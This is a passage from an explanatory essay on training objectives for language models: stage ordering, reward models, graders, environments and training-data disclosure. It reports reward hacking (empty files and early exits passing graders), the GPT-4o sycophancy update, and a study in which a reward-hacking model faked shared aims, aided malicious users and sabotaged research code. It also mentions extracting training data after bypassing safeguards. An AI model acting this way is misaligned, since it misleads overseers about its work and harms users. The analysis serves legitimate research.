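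When the order was reversed, with distillation followed by 260 steps of reinforcement learning, the students reached between 38.5% and 43.1%. The prompts used for each kind of training differed between the two sequences, so the gap of ten points or more is not due to order alone, but it is large enough that order probably accounts for much of it.

Accuracy also depended on how long the earlier stages ran. A student that switched from distillation to reinforcement learning after 50 steps, when its accuracy was at its peak, ended at 43.1%, while students that switched later ended between 38.5% and 40.8%. A warm-up of 25 fine-tuning steps before distillation led to 30.9%. A warm-up of 75 to 150 steps led to about 35%, and further fine-tuning added little.

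Models with similar benchmark scores can differ in ways that appear only after further training, which is perhaps the most awkward result for anyone who wants to reconstruct an objective from a model's behaviour. Acikgoz and colleagues prepared some student models by fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions and others by distillation from the same teacher. The two groups began reinforcement learning with similar accuracy, the fine-tuned group slightly ahead. After 260 steps, no fine-tuned student scored above 36.8%, while every distilled student did. The experiments used small models and mostly maths problems, and Acikgoz and colleagues leave open whether the pattern holds at larger scale.

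Ettinger and colleagues started from the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Think model and applied preference training alone, 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning alone, or one after the other. Comparing the results gives a rough check of whether the gains in score add up. If they do, the gain from both stages together would equal the sum of the gains from each alone.

| Benchmark | Fine-tuned only | + preference training | + reinforcement learning | Both, if gains added up | Both, measured |
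|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten | 70.1 | 72.7 | 71.9 | 74.5 | 74.1 |
| GPQA (science questions) | 45.8 | 48.6 | 42.7 | 45.5 | 50.2 |
| BigBenchHard (reasoning) | 84.1 | 83.7 | 83.2 | 82.8 | 86.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 70.7 | 78.0 | 73.4 |

The prediction for the average score is off by less than half a point, which supports the view that the stages' effects add up. It misses most on the three individual benchmarks in the table, by 4 to 5 points, and is too low on two of them and too high on the third. On the other seven it misses by 0.3 to 3.3 points. On BigBenchHard, each stage alone lowered the score slightly, but the two together raised it by 2.7 points. These misses do not directly refute the ideal formula, because each figure comes from a single run and the formula adds log-probabilities rather than benchmark scores. Still, the effects of each stage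 alone were enough to predict the model's average score after both stages, but not some of its particular skills.

In *Construting Reverse Thinking* (2026), one round of fine-tuning on two merged datasets improved average accuracy less than fine-tuning on one dataset and then on the other. *Beyond Two-Stage Training* (2025) compared models during reinforcement learning on maths problems, with and without fine-tuning beforehand. The fine-tuned model started clearly ahead, but its lead shrank as training went on. The influence of an earlier objective can thus fade during a later stage, so its effect on the finished model depends on how long the later stage lasted.

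The objective can still be called known despite these results, because a developer can also record the order of the stages, the run lengths and the merges. Ai2 did so for Olmo 3, and anyone with enough money could repeat the process. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of the first 32-billion-parameter Think model at about $2.75 million, for 56 days on 1,024 processors. But "objective" then refers to a whole training history rather than a short formula. A short formula lets a scientist predict something about a model before training it. With a history like Olmo 3's, a scientist who wants to know what would have happened if two stages had been swapped mostly has to train the model again.

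## Reward models, graders and environments

The last section took the reward $r(x,y)$ as given, but during training something has to compute it for every answer the model writes. For a maths problem, a short program can compare the model's result with a stored one. Nobody can write such a program for a letter of condolence, so developers collect judgements about which of two letters is better and train a second network, the reward model, to predict them. The reward then comes from this network, so the training objective of the language model contains the result of an earlier training run.

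### Fitting a reward to preferences

Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians introduced in 1952 for ranking things by comparing them in pairs. Each answer has a score, and the probability that a judge prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma(r_a - r_b)$$

The function $\sigma$ is the same as in the DPO loss. The probability is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when they differ by 1, and 95% when they differ by 3.

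The network that computes the scores usually starts as a copy of an existing language model, with a new last layer that outputs one number instead of a probability for every token. If $\phi$ stands for its weights, $y_c$ for the answer a judge chose and $y_r$ for the one the judge rejected, training lowers the average of

$$L_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)$$

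The developer then freezes $\phi$ and trains the language model to earn high scores from $r_\phi$. The objective still fits on one line, but $r_\phi$ contains billions of parameters set by training rather than by hand.

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers write guidelines about qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness, which crowdworkers interpret as they choose between answers. The reward model has to fit all these choices by assigning each answer a single number.

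Suppose that judges prefer the more agreeable of two answers 60% of the time. (The figure is invented.) The reward gap that fits this best is

$$r_a - r_b = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$$

With a penalty weight of $\beta = 0.1$, the KL-penalised optimum from the last section multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by $e^{0.405/0.1} = 1.5^{10} \approx 58$. A model that began with even odds would end up giving the agreeable answer 98% of the time, although the judges preferred it only 60% of the time. It would match the judges' 60% only if $\beta$ were 1. A model that began by giving the agreeable answer only 5% of the time would end up giving it 75% of the time.

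Very different groups of judges can also produce the same 60%. Each judge might pick the agreeable answer six times out of ten, or 60% of the judges might always pick it while the other 40% never do. The Bradley-Terry loss averages over pairs without regard to who judged them, so it gives the same gap of 0.41 in both cases. In the second case, the model would give the agreeable answer 98% of the time to everyone, including people like the 40% who never picked it.

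The example concerns a pair of answers that judges have compared. During training, however, the language model writes new answers that no judge has seen, and their scores depend on how the reward model generalises. Training also pushes the language model towards the highest-scoring answers, so it tends to find answers that the reward model scores too highly. To predict the result, one needs to know how the reward model scores answers very different from those in its training pairs.

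### What reward models favour

Christian and colleagues tested this on ten open reward models with between 2 and 27 billion parameters, most of them near the top of the RewardBench benchmark. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and about 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2. Scoring every token gives the complete ranking of one-token answers without sampling.

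Two models from the same developer gave noticeably different rankings. The one built on Gemma gave high scores to "love", "wonder", "hope" and "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. The one built on Llama ranked "freedom" above "love". The lowest-ranked items were mostly slurs and words for violence for the Gemma-based model, and mostly fragments of computer code for the Llama-based model. Both also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. Christian and colleagues think this is probably because such words appear disproportionately in unsafe or rejected answers in the preference data.

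Christian and colleagues then compared the models' rankings with a human ranking from the website EloEverything, where 12,515 users had made about 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average $\tau$ between a model and the human ranking was 0.29, which means that about 65% of pairs were in the same order in both, compared with 50% for random orderings. The average between two models was 0.55, or about 78% of pairs. People ranked "Universe" first, but its average rank among the models was 320. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, one ranked "Sports bra" first and another "Gödel, Escher, Bach".

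The comparison with people is rather weak evidence that the models are wrong, because the website's users are volunteers who saw pictures and answered a slightly different question. The comparison between models doesn't have this problem, since they all scored the same items for the same question. Their disagreement shows that "trained on human preferences" does not identify a single objective.

Reward models also differ in the numerical scale of their scores. Across the vocabulary, the average score was −30.4 for one model and 16.6 for another. The averages do not affect training, which depends only on differences between scores. But the variance, which ranged from less than 0.001 to about 12, does affect it, because the KL-penalised optimum depends on the reward divided by $\beta$. Unless the developer rescales the scores, the same $\beta$ allows a much larger change to the language model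 under one reward model than under another.

Some of the differences come from the language model on which a reward model is built. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, extended the method to 54 versions of the question and used psychologists' word lists for agency (such as "success" and "skills") and communion (such as "love" and "friends"). For questions about the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing. The same difference appeared in the word probabilities of the Llama and Gemma language models, both before and after instruction tuning.

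These ten reward models came from several developers, so the team also ran a controlled experiment. They trained pairs of reward models, one starting from a Llama model with 3 billion weights and the other from a Gemma model with 2 billion. Both models in a pair had the same preference data, loss and training settings. In a run on about 77,000 preferences, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed over the first few thousand steps, and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training without ever closing.

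In controlled runs with 13,000 to 106,000 preferences, more data reduced the difference between reward models built on Llama and Gemma, but it took roughly 100,000 preferences to reduce it substantially. In a further trial, reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after 100,000. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models differed strikingly even after more than 630,000, although that team had used a method designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities, which may have preserved its biases too. The controlled runs used small models and tracked two groups of words, so they do not show how much data a frontier developer would need.

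Explaining a reward model by its training, as Lillicrap and Kording would advise, therefore requires knowing more than the preference data. Someone who had read every preference pair could not have predicted whether the reward model would favour "freedom" or "love", because that also depended on the corpus used to train the underlying language model, which developers assembled for another purpose.

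Preference data is easier to understand than one might expect from its size. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) studied seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. They summarized each answer numerically and computed the difference between the two summaries in each pair. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then described each difference using a few of 32 features, and a language model gave the features names such as "uses emojis". They then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, with length held constant.

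With about four active features per pair, this method achieved on average 67% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. The features also brought out some preferences that developers would not want:

| Dataset | Feature of an answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (public votes on chatbots) | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
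| HH-RLHF (helpfulness and harmlessness) | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Community Alignment (values-guided conversations) | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

Results like the one in the last row are easy to misread. Three quarters of the annotators in that dataset describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, and when Movva and colleagues read the examples, they concluded that the annotators disliked sustainability advice because it was irrelevant to the question. A reward model trained on these pairs might still learn to penalise the topic where it is relevant. The estimates are also correlations, so a feature that predicts a choice may not have caused it, but a reward model can learn from a correlation just as well.

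Many developers mix preference datasets, which may contradict each other. LMArena voters penalise refusals most of all, while the HH-RLHF annotators prefer answers that deflect unethical requests. Flippant jokes make an answer more likely to win on LMArena but less likely to win in HH-RLHF. The proportions of the mixture then determine which preference prevails, much as the share of chess reports determined the probability of a draw.

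Movva and colleagues also used their findings to change a reward model in a predictable way. They took the 1,000 LMArena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, swapped the chosen and rejected answers, and retrained the model. Its accuracy on a set of safety questions rose from 8.9%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, to 46.2%, without a measurable loss elsewhere. This is good evidence for objective-level explanation, because they used a few readable features of the data to predict a fault in the trained network and work out how to correct it. But they needed the data to do this, and the features left about a third of the reward model's predictive signal unexplained.

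### Several rewards at once

Commercial developers rarely rely on one reward. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28 and later explained what happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

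According to OpenAI, its reinforcement learning combined various reward signals, including whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, and whether users liked them. The signals and their weights shaped the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving users' stored memories and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

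An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that flattery lowers an answer's score by 1 on the primary signal and raises it by 1.5 on a signal from users, and that the total reward gives the user signal a weight of $w$ and the primary signal the rest. The effect of flattery on the total is

$$-1\cdot(1-w) + 1.5\,w = 2.5\,w - 1$$

Flattery lowers the reward when $w$ is below 0.4 and raises it when $w$ is above 0.4. The change is −0.25 at $w = 0.3$ and +0.25 at $w = 0.5$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a starting model that flatters half the time, the ideal model would flatter 8% of the time at $w = 0.3$ and 92% at $w = 0.5$. An outsider who knew both signals but not the weight could not tell whether training encouraged or discouraged flattery.

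If the weight starts at 0.2 and the developer considers two changes that each add 0.12, either change alone brings the weight to 0.32, and flattery still lowers the reward by 0.2. Both changes together bring the weight to 0.44, and flattery then raises the reward by 0.1. A developer who tests the changes separately will see a model that avoids flattery each time, and may then combine them and release a model that flatters. OpenAI has not published its weights, so outsiders cannot check whether the April update worked like this, but the arithmetic is consistent with the company's account.

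OpenAI released the update even though it had all the information that an outsider lacked. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations it required before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. A trial with a small number of users suggested that they liked the model, but OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. A model rewarded for earning thumbs-up should do well on that measure, so the trial was not an independent check.

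The weight given to each part of a reward can also affect how long a model reasons. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes an open-weight model whose reward for reasoning combined correctness with a length penalty and a reward for keeping to one language. DeepSeek-AI also trained an experimental variant with a smaller length penalty. On a set of competition maths problems, the variant used about 23,000 tokens per answer instead of 16,000 and scored 96.0% instead of 93.1%. The penalty cannot account for the whole difference, because the variant was trained only on reasoning data and with an additional dataset of proofs. Still, someone who knew only that the model "was rewarded for correct answers" would not know about the length penalty, which is one reason its reasoning ends when it does.

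### Environments

Training a model to answer chat prompts requires only the prompts and a score for each answer. A developer who wants to train a model to repair software or plan a journey needs an environment in which the model can use tools, change things and see the results. The developer also needs a grader, which may run test code or apply a rubric (a list of things a good result should contain).

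DeepSeek-V3.2 trained on 85,267 such tasks:

| Kind of task | Tasks | Environment | Source of the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 50,275 | Real search tools | Written by models |
| Repairing software | 24,667 | Real code | Extracted from the internet |
| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | Real code notebooks | Extracted from the internet |
| General tasks with tools | 4,417 | Built by a model | Written by models |

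A language-model agent automatically built the 1,827 environments used for the general tasks. In the report's example, the model has to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating any city, hotel or restaurant, and the second-day spending limits depend on the price of the hotel. The agent first gathers data about cities, hotels and restaurants and writes tools for looking it up. It then writes a simple task, a solution and a program that checks solutions. If the solution fails the check, the agent revises either the solution or the checking program until the solution passes. It repeats the process with harder versions of the task.

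In these environments, a language model writes both the tasks and the programs that check the answers, and it changes a checking program when the reference solution fails. This is often right, because a checking program can contain mistakes. But a solution that passes is only shown to be consistent with the checker, and both could reflect the same misreading of the task.

Afterwards, DeepSeek-AI kept only the tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts. This removes impossible tasks, on which the model would have learned nothing. However, a task counts as solved whenever its checker accepts an answer, so a task with no proper solution can survive this filter if its checker accepts an improper one.

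Newer reports describe similar methods. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes thousands of environments for professional work, such as analysing documents and using specialised software. Xiaomi refined the rubrics repeatedly and used a copy of MiMo-V2.6, taken after supervised fine-tuning, as the grader during reinforcement learning. A change in the fine-tuning data would therefore change both the model that enters reinforcement learning and the reward it receives. This breaks the assumption, made in the formula for adding up stages, that each reward is fixed independently of earlier stages.

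Some environments use a language model to simulate the system that the trained model interacts with, such as a booking system, instead of running a real one. *ToolVerse* (2026), which proposes a way to build real executable environments, lists the drawbacks of simulated environments: they hallucinate, contradict themselves, lose track of earlier changes and reveal little about how they work. A model trained in such a simulation also adapts to these faults to the extent that they affect the reward.

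Developers also buy environments from other companies. TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley bets big on 'environments' to train AI agents* (2025) cited a report that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them within a year. A developer that buys an environment can get its code, which shows how the reward is computed. But the people who decided what the tests should check and what they could leave out work for the vendor, so the knowledge needed to judge whether a grader measures the right thing may be spread across several companies.

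### When the grader accepts the wrong thing

*UI-Mate* (2026), a report on models that operate computers through the screen, states a minimum condition for a usable grader. If $\mathcal{E}_0$ is the state of the computer at the start and $\mathcal{E}^*$ is a reference state in which someone has done the task, the grader $R$ must satisfy

$$R(\mathcal{E}_0) = 0, \qquad R(\mathcal{E}^*) = 1$$

This condition requires a grader to give no credit for doing nothing and full credit for the reference solution. If the computer could end up in 1,000 different states, the condition would fix the reward for two of them and leave 998 open. For example, the instruction might be to save a list of invoices sorted by date, while the grader checks only that a file with the right name exists. The grader meets the condition because no such file exists at the start and the reference solution creates one, but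 it would also give full marks to an empty file with that name. For this reason, the UI-Mate team added a step in which it tests each grader against the meaning of the instruction and repairs it.

Reinforcement learning is good at finding such gaps, and the group-mean rule from the last section shows why. If eight attempts at a hard task include seven honest attempts that fail and one empty file that passes, the mean reward is 0.125. The empty file gets an advantage of 0.875 and each honest attempt gets −0.125. Training makes the trick more likely and the honest attempts less likely. On harder tasks, the trick is more often the only attempt that gets any reward.

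Researchers call this *reward hacking*, and *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, calls it "the common failure" in training agents. The survey also points out that a benchmark score can't reveal it. The score measures how well the trained model did, not whether the reward used to train it was sound.

Developers try to close the gaps before training. DeepSeek-AI kept a software task only if the known correct fix made at least one failing test pass and no passing test fail. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering out test code that did not work and removing the test files that trigger a bug, so that the model could not use them as a shortcut. *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes using graders hidden from the model to train it to build web pages. The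 developers compare the graders' judgements with a second signal and remove an environment when the two diverge. Hiding a grader makes cheating harder but cannot rule it out, because every reward gives the model some information about what the grader accepts.

These precautions suggest that developers expect the reward in the code to differ from the reward they intended. The difference can have effects far from the environment where it arose, as Anthropic researchers found in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025). They taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either through additional training documents or through the prompt. Then they trained it by reinforcement learning in coding environments from Anthropic's production training. One of the tricks was the early exit imagined in the first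 section, in which a program quits before the tests can fail.

The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to misbehave in ways that no grader had rewarded. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and, when asked to work on the research project's own code, sometimes tried to sabotage it. Further training on ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chat, but the misbehaviour persisted when it worked as an agent. The experiment shows that a fault in a few graders can alter behaviour on tasks those graders never scored. It does not show how often this happens in normal training, because MacDiarmid and colleagues had deliberately taught the model about the tricks.

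### Are written rules easier to know?

Someone who believes that the objective is known could argue that it becomes easier to know as more of the training moves from reward models to environments with checked tasks. Engineers can read, run and correct test code. If a checker for travel plans fails to compare the restaurant's city with the hotel's, a reader can find the omission in the code, whereas nobody can find a line in a reward model that makes it score "freedom" above "love".

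The tasks are few enough for a developer to read them all, unlike the documents in a pretraining corpus. At ten minutes each, one person would need about seven working years to read all 85,267 DeepSeek-V3.2 tasks and their checks, so a team of thirty could finish in about three months. An auditor with access to the code could read a sample of the tasks and checks.

But many environments use a language model as the grader instead of a rule. DeepSeek-V3.2's training used one with a separate rubric for each general prompt, and MiMo-V2.6's training used a fine-tuned copy of MiMo-V2.6 itself. Anyone can read a rubric that requires "a clear summary of the risks", but what counts as clear depends on the grading model's judgement, which has the same kind of history as a reward model's. The argument about legible rules applies fully only where a program alone computes the score.

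Even there, a person who reads the tests learns what they check but may not think of every way to pass them. The early exit is an example. An engineer could read the code many times without seeing the problem. Once someone has noticed it, the explanation takes a sentence, and the engineer can confirm it by pointing to the code that records the pass. Written rules therefore make it much easier to explain a behaviour after it has appeared, but they help less with predicting it.

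In another experiment, MacDiarmid and colleagues told the model during training that cheating on these tasks was acceptable. It still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. The graders were the same as in the other runs, so comparing them would not have revealed any difference. A complete training record would include the added instruction, because prompts are part of the training data. But predicting the instruction's effect would also require knowing how a model generalises from being told that it may cheat.

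## What is disclosed about training data

MacDiarmid and colleagues could see what one added instruction did because they had the prompts, graders and logs of every run. Outsiders usually have only the model's answers, a system card (the report a developer publishes with a model, mostly about safety) and the short data summary that the law now requires. In the football and chess example, one missing proportion was enough to prevent a precise prediction. For most frontier models, outsiders lack nearly all the proportions and many of the sources.

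### Data statements in system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the training data in one paragraph. It lists public information from the internet, information OpenAI gets through partners, and information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". It also mentions filtering for quality, personal information and harmful content. A second paragraph explains that reinforcement learning teaches the model to think before it answers, but does not identify the tasks or the rewards.

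Anthropic says even less about its data. The system card for *Claude Fable 5* and the related Mythos 5 describes "a proprietary mix" of public internet information, public and private datasets, and *synthetic data*, which is data generated by models. Anthropic used almost the same sentence for the earlier Opus 4.7 and added that it had removed duplicates and filtered the data with classifiers. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) lists data separately for the two main phases: web documents, code, images, audio and video for pretraining, and instructions with answers, human preference data and examples of tool use for post-training.

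None of these statements gives amounts. A corpus with 1% synthetic data and one with 50% would both fit Anthropic's description. The brief remarks about filtering also leave much unspecified, which matters because filtering changes what the loss averages over. If a passage appears 100 times on the web and the developer keeps one copy, its weight in the average falls by a factor of about 100.

Developers attribute changes in behaviour to these unpublished details. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* calls Astra better aligned than its predecessor and credits changes ranging from "the composition of our pre-training data to our grading during reinforcement learning". Anyone trying to explain the improvement from the training objective would need to know these details.

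### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures how much companies disclose about their main models. A company gets one point for each piece of information it discloses from a list of 100. The team contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of these wrote their own reports, and the team compiled reports for the other six from public documents. Two researchers scored each item independently and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions. The companies could then respond with corrections or new disclosures, and their scores rose by almost ten points on average.

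The final average was 40.69. Wan and colleagues give it as 40 in their abstract, as does Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), which announced the result. The Index's own website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), correctly rounds it to 41. There seems to be no 2026 edition of the Index, although Wan and colleagues published the 2025 paper in a journal in 2026.

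The average was 58 in 2024, but part of the fall since then comes from changes in the Index. The team replaced 55 of the 100 items, left nine unchanged and made several others stricter. It also added four companies, which scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without these four, the 2025 average would have been about 49. Still, seven of the nine companies scored in both years did worse in 2025, and Meta fell from 60 to 31.

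Twelve items cover how a company acquired its data, including its largest sources of each kind. Five more cover the data's size, languages and subject areas, whether any outsider has access to it, and whether the description is detailed enough for someone to recreate the data.

| Company | Acquisition of data | Properties of data |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% |
| Writer | 58% | 40% |
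| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
| Alibaba | 17% | 20% |
| DeepSeek | 17% | 20% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 | 31% | 15% |

AI21 Labs earned nearly every point for describing where its data came from and none for describing what the data consisted of.

A company can release its model's weights and still disclose little about its training data. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta all released weights, but the only property of their data they disclosed was its size. DeepSeek scored 32 overall on the Index, and Alibaba scored 26. IBM scored 95, the highest total in the Index's three editions. According to Stanford HAI, IBM is the only company that describes its data well enough for outsiders to replicate it and lets outside parties such as auditors see it.

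Only about half of the companies disclosed their training stages and the objective of each, fewer than in earlier editions. This is a problem for the claim that the objective is the one thing we know about a network, because the public does not even have a full list of training objectives for the other half. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to report the model's abilities. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether a high score on a maths test comes from learning general methods or from training on very similar questions.

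### Why developers keep their data secret

Companies give commercial reasons for withholding details of their training data. *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, argued in a lawsuit that its datasets and how it uses them are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public". This is plausible, since a developer may pay for many experiments to find a good data mixture, and a competitor could copy that mixture from a one-page description.

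Wan and colleagues also point to copyright as a reason for companies to withhold their data sources. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one case, and a detailed list of sources could give other rightsholders the evidence they need to sue. Some companies also cite security as a reason for withholding certain information.

These pressures can't be the whole explanation, because the companies differ so much. IBM earned all 34 points for information about the resources that went into a model, and two companies earned none. Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency is largely a choice. IBM's example shows that full disclosure is possible, but it is weaker evidence about how much a frontier developer would lose by disclosing. IBM put the total cost of its 8-billion-parameter Granite model at about $10 million and sells mainly to businesses, so its data recipe is probably worth less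 to competitors than OpenAI's.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the aims of this requirement as providing transparency and helping people exercise their rights, especially over copyright and personal data. Providers fill in a template that sets "a common minimal baseline", according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

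The duty to publish a summary of training data has applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. Shortly afterwards, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that most of the summaries it had graded earned a C for transparency and between a C− and a D for usefulness. The lab's undated page *GPAI Training Transparency* has higher counts, with 80 summaries found and 46 missing.

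The purpose of the template explains some of its gaps. A photographer who wants to know whether a company used her pictures does not need to know whether photographs made up 2% or 4% of the data. The Act separately requires most providers to keep technical documentation on the training process, the data and what the model is designed to optimise. Providers don't have to publish this documentation, but the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can ask to see it, so its officials could know much more than the public.

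California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), the law requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets that covers twelve topics. It does not expressly require a list of individual works.

xAI sued just before the law took effect and argued that it violates the company's constitutional rights, including free speech. In March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to block the law because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win, according to Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). xAI appealed. At the hearing on 18 November the judges seemed sceptical of its case, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according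 to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. Even if xAI loses, the public will get a high-level summary and not the data.

### What the published summaries leave out

Two of the European summaries cover recent frontier models: OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. The table compares what they disclose with the information an objective-level explanation would use.

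| Information needed | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Named public sources | Common Crawl | Common Crawl, and datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face |
| Proportion of each source | Not given | Not given |
| Models that wrote synthetic data | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, and unnamed internal and outside models | Unnamed models, some of them unreleased Anthropic models |
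| Preference data | Not mentioned | Mentioned, without amounts |
| Rewards, graders and environments | Not given | Not given |
| Order and length of stages | Not given | Not given |

Naming Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, as a source reveals little about the training data, because developers filter it in very different ways. The size bands are also wide. The middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so it would include both Olmo 3's 5.5-trillion-token corpus and a corpus thousands of times smaller. The top band has no upper limit.

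An outsider can't use such summaries to explain why two models differ. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* describes the text data in the same general terms as the summary for GPT-6 Astra and gives the same size band. OpenAI also states that its figures for Astra apply to all later releases of that model. It could therefore change the model's behaviour between two releases by changing the preference data or the graders, and the same summary would cover both.

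The summaries contain some useful clues. Anthropic says it may train on chats when users allow it or submit feedback, for example with the thumbs buttons, and on data from employees' use of internal-only models. OpenAI says that professionals created examples of real office work. If Astra were unusually good at writing memos, these examples would be a reasonable first guess at the cause. But testing that guess would require access to the examples, or at least knowing how many there were and how OpenAI graded the answers.

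*Claude Opus 5* (2026), by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, gives Anthropic's summary a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. It objects, among other things, that Anthropic did not list the models that wrote its synthetic data. The lab grades summaries on clarity, completeness and usefulness to the people affected, so a summary could get an A and still lack information a scientist needs.

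### Inferring the data from outside

Developers may not need to publish the data, because the finished product contains traces of it. In *Data Mixture Inference*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) found such traces in the tokenizer. A common kind of tokenizer starts from single bytes, joins the most frequent neighbouring pair in a sample of text into a new token, and repeats this thousands of times. The order of these merges therefore ranks the pairs by how common they were.

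A small calculation shows what one can learn from the order. Suppose that "t" followed by "h" makes up 3% of all pairs in English prose, and that two spaces in a row make up 6% of all pairs in computer code. Suppose also that neither pair occurs in the other kind of text. (The figures are invented.) If a share $\lambda$ of the sample is code, and the tokenizer merged "th" before the two spaces, then

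$$3(1-\lambda) > 6\lambda \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \lambda < \tfrac{1}{3}$$

Each further merge adds more inequalities, and together they can greatly narrow the possible proportions. Hayase and colleagues solved for the mixture that best fits all the inequalities. This gave estimates of two figures that no developer had published: about 60% of the data behind GPT-3.5's tokenizer was code, and 39% of the data behind GPT-4o's was in languages other than English.

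However, a developer can train the tokenizer on one sample and the model on a different mixture. Developers also reuse tokenizers. Hayase and colleagues found that Meta had built Llama 3's tokenizer by extending GPT-3.5's, so many of its merges reflect OpenAI's choices rather than Meta's. The method also gives only the shares of broad categories for which the researcher has sample texts. It can separate Python from French but gives no information about preference pairs or rewards.

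Researchers can also recover some training data by prompting a model to reproduce it. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually began producing other text, some of it copied from its training data. With about $200 of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues extracted nearly all of a published book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards, but only about 4% from GPT-4.1 before it refused to continue.

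If a model reproduces a long passage verbatim, that is strong evidence that the text, or a copy of it, was in the training data. Failing to extract a passage is only weak evidence that it was absent, because the model may have seen it once without memorising it, or may have learned to refuse. Models memorise text more readily when it appears many times in the corpus, so extracted passages are not a fair sample for estimating the proportions of different kinds of text in it.

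Researchers can sometimes recover post-training data in the same way. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, prompted open-weight models with the special markers that open a chat turn. The models generated questions and answers that closely resembled their post-training data, including data from reinforcement learning. This helps researchers work out which tasks a developer chose. The reward is harder to recover because the training code uses it to calculate the update and doesn't have to give it to the model as text.

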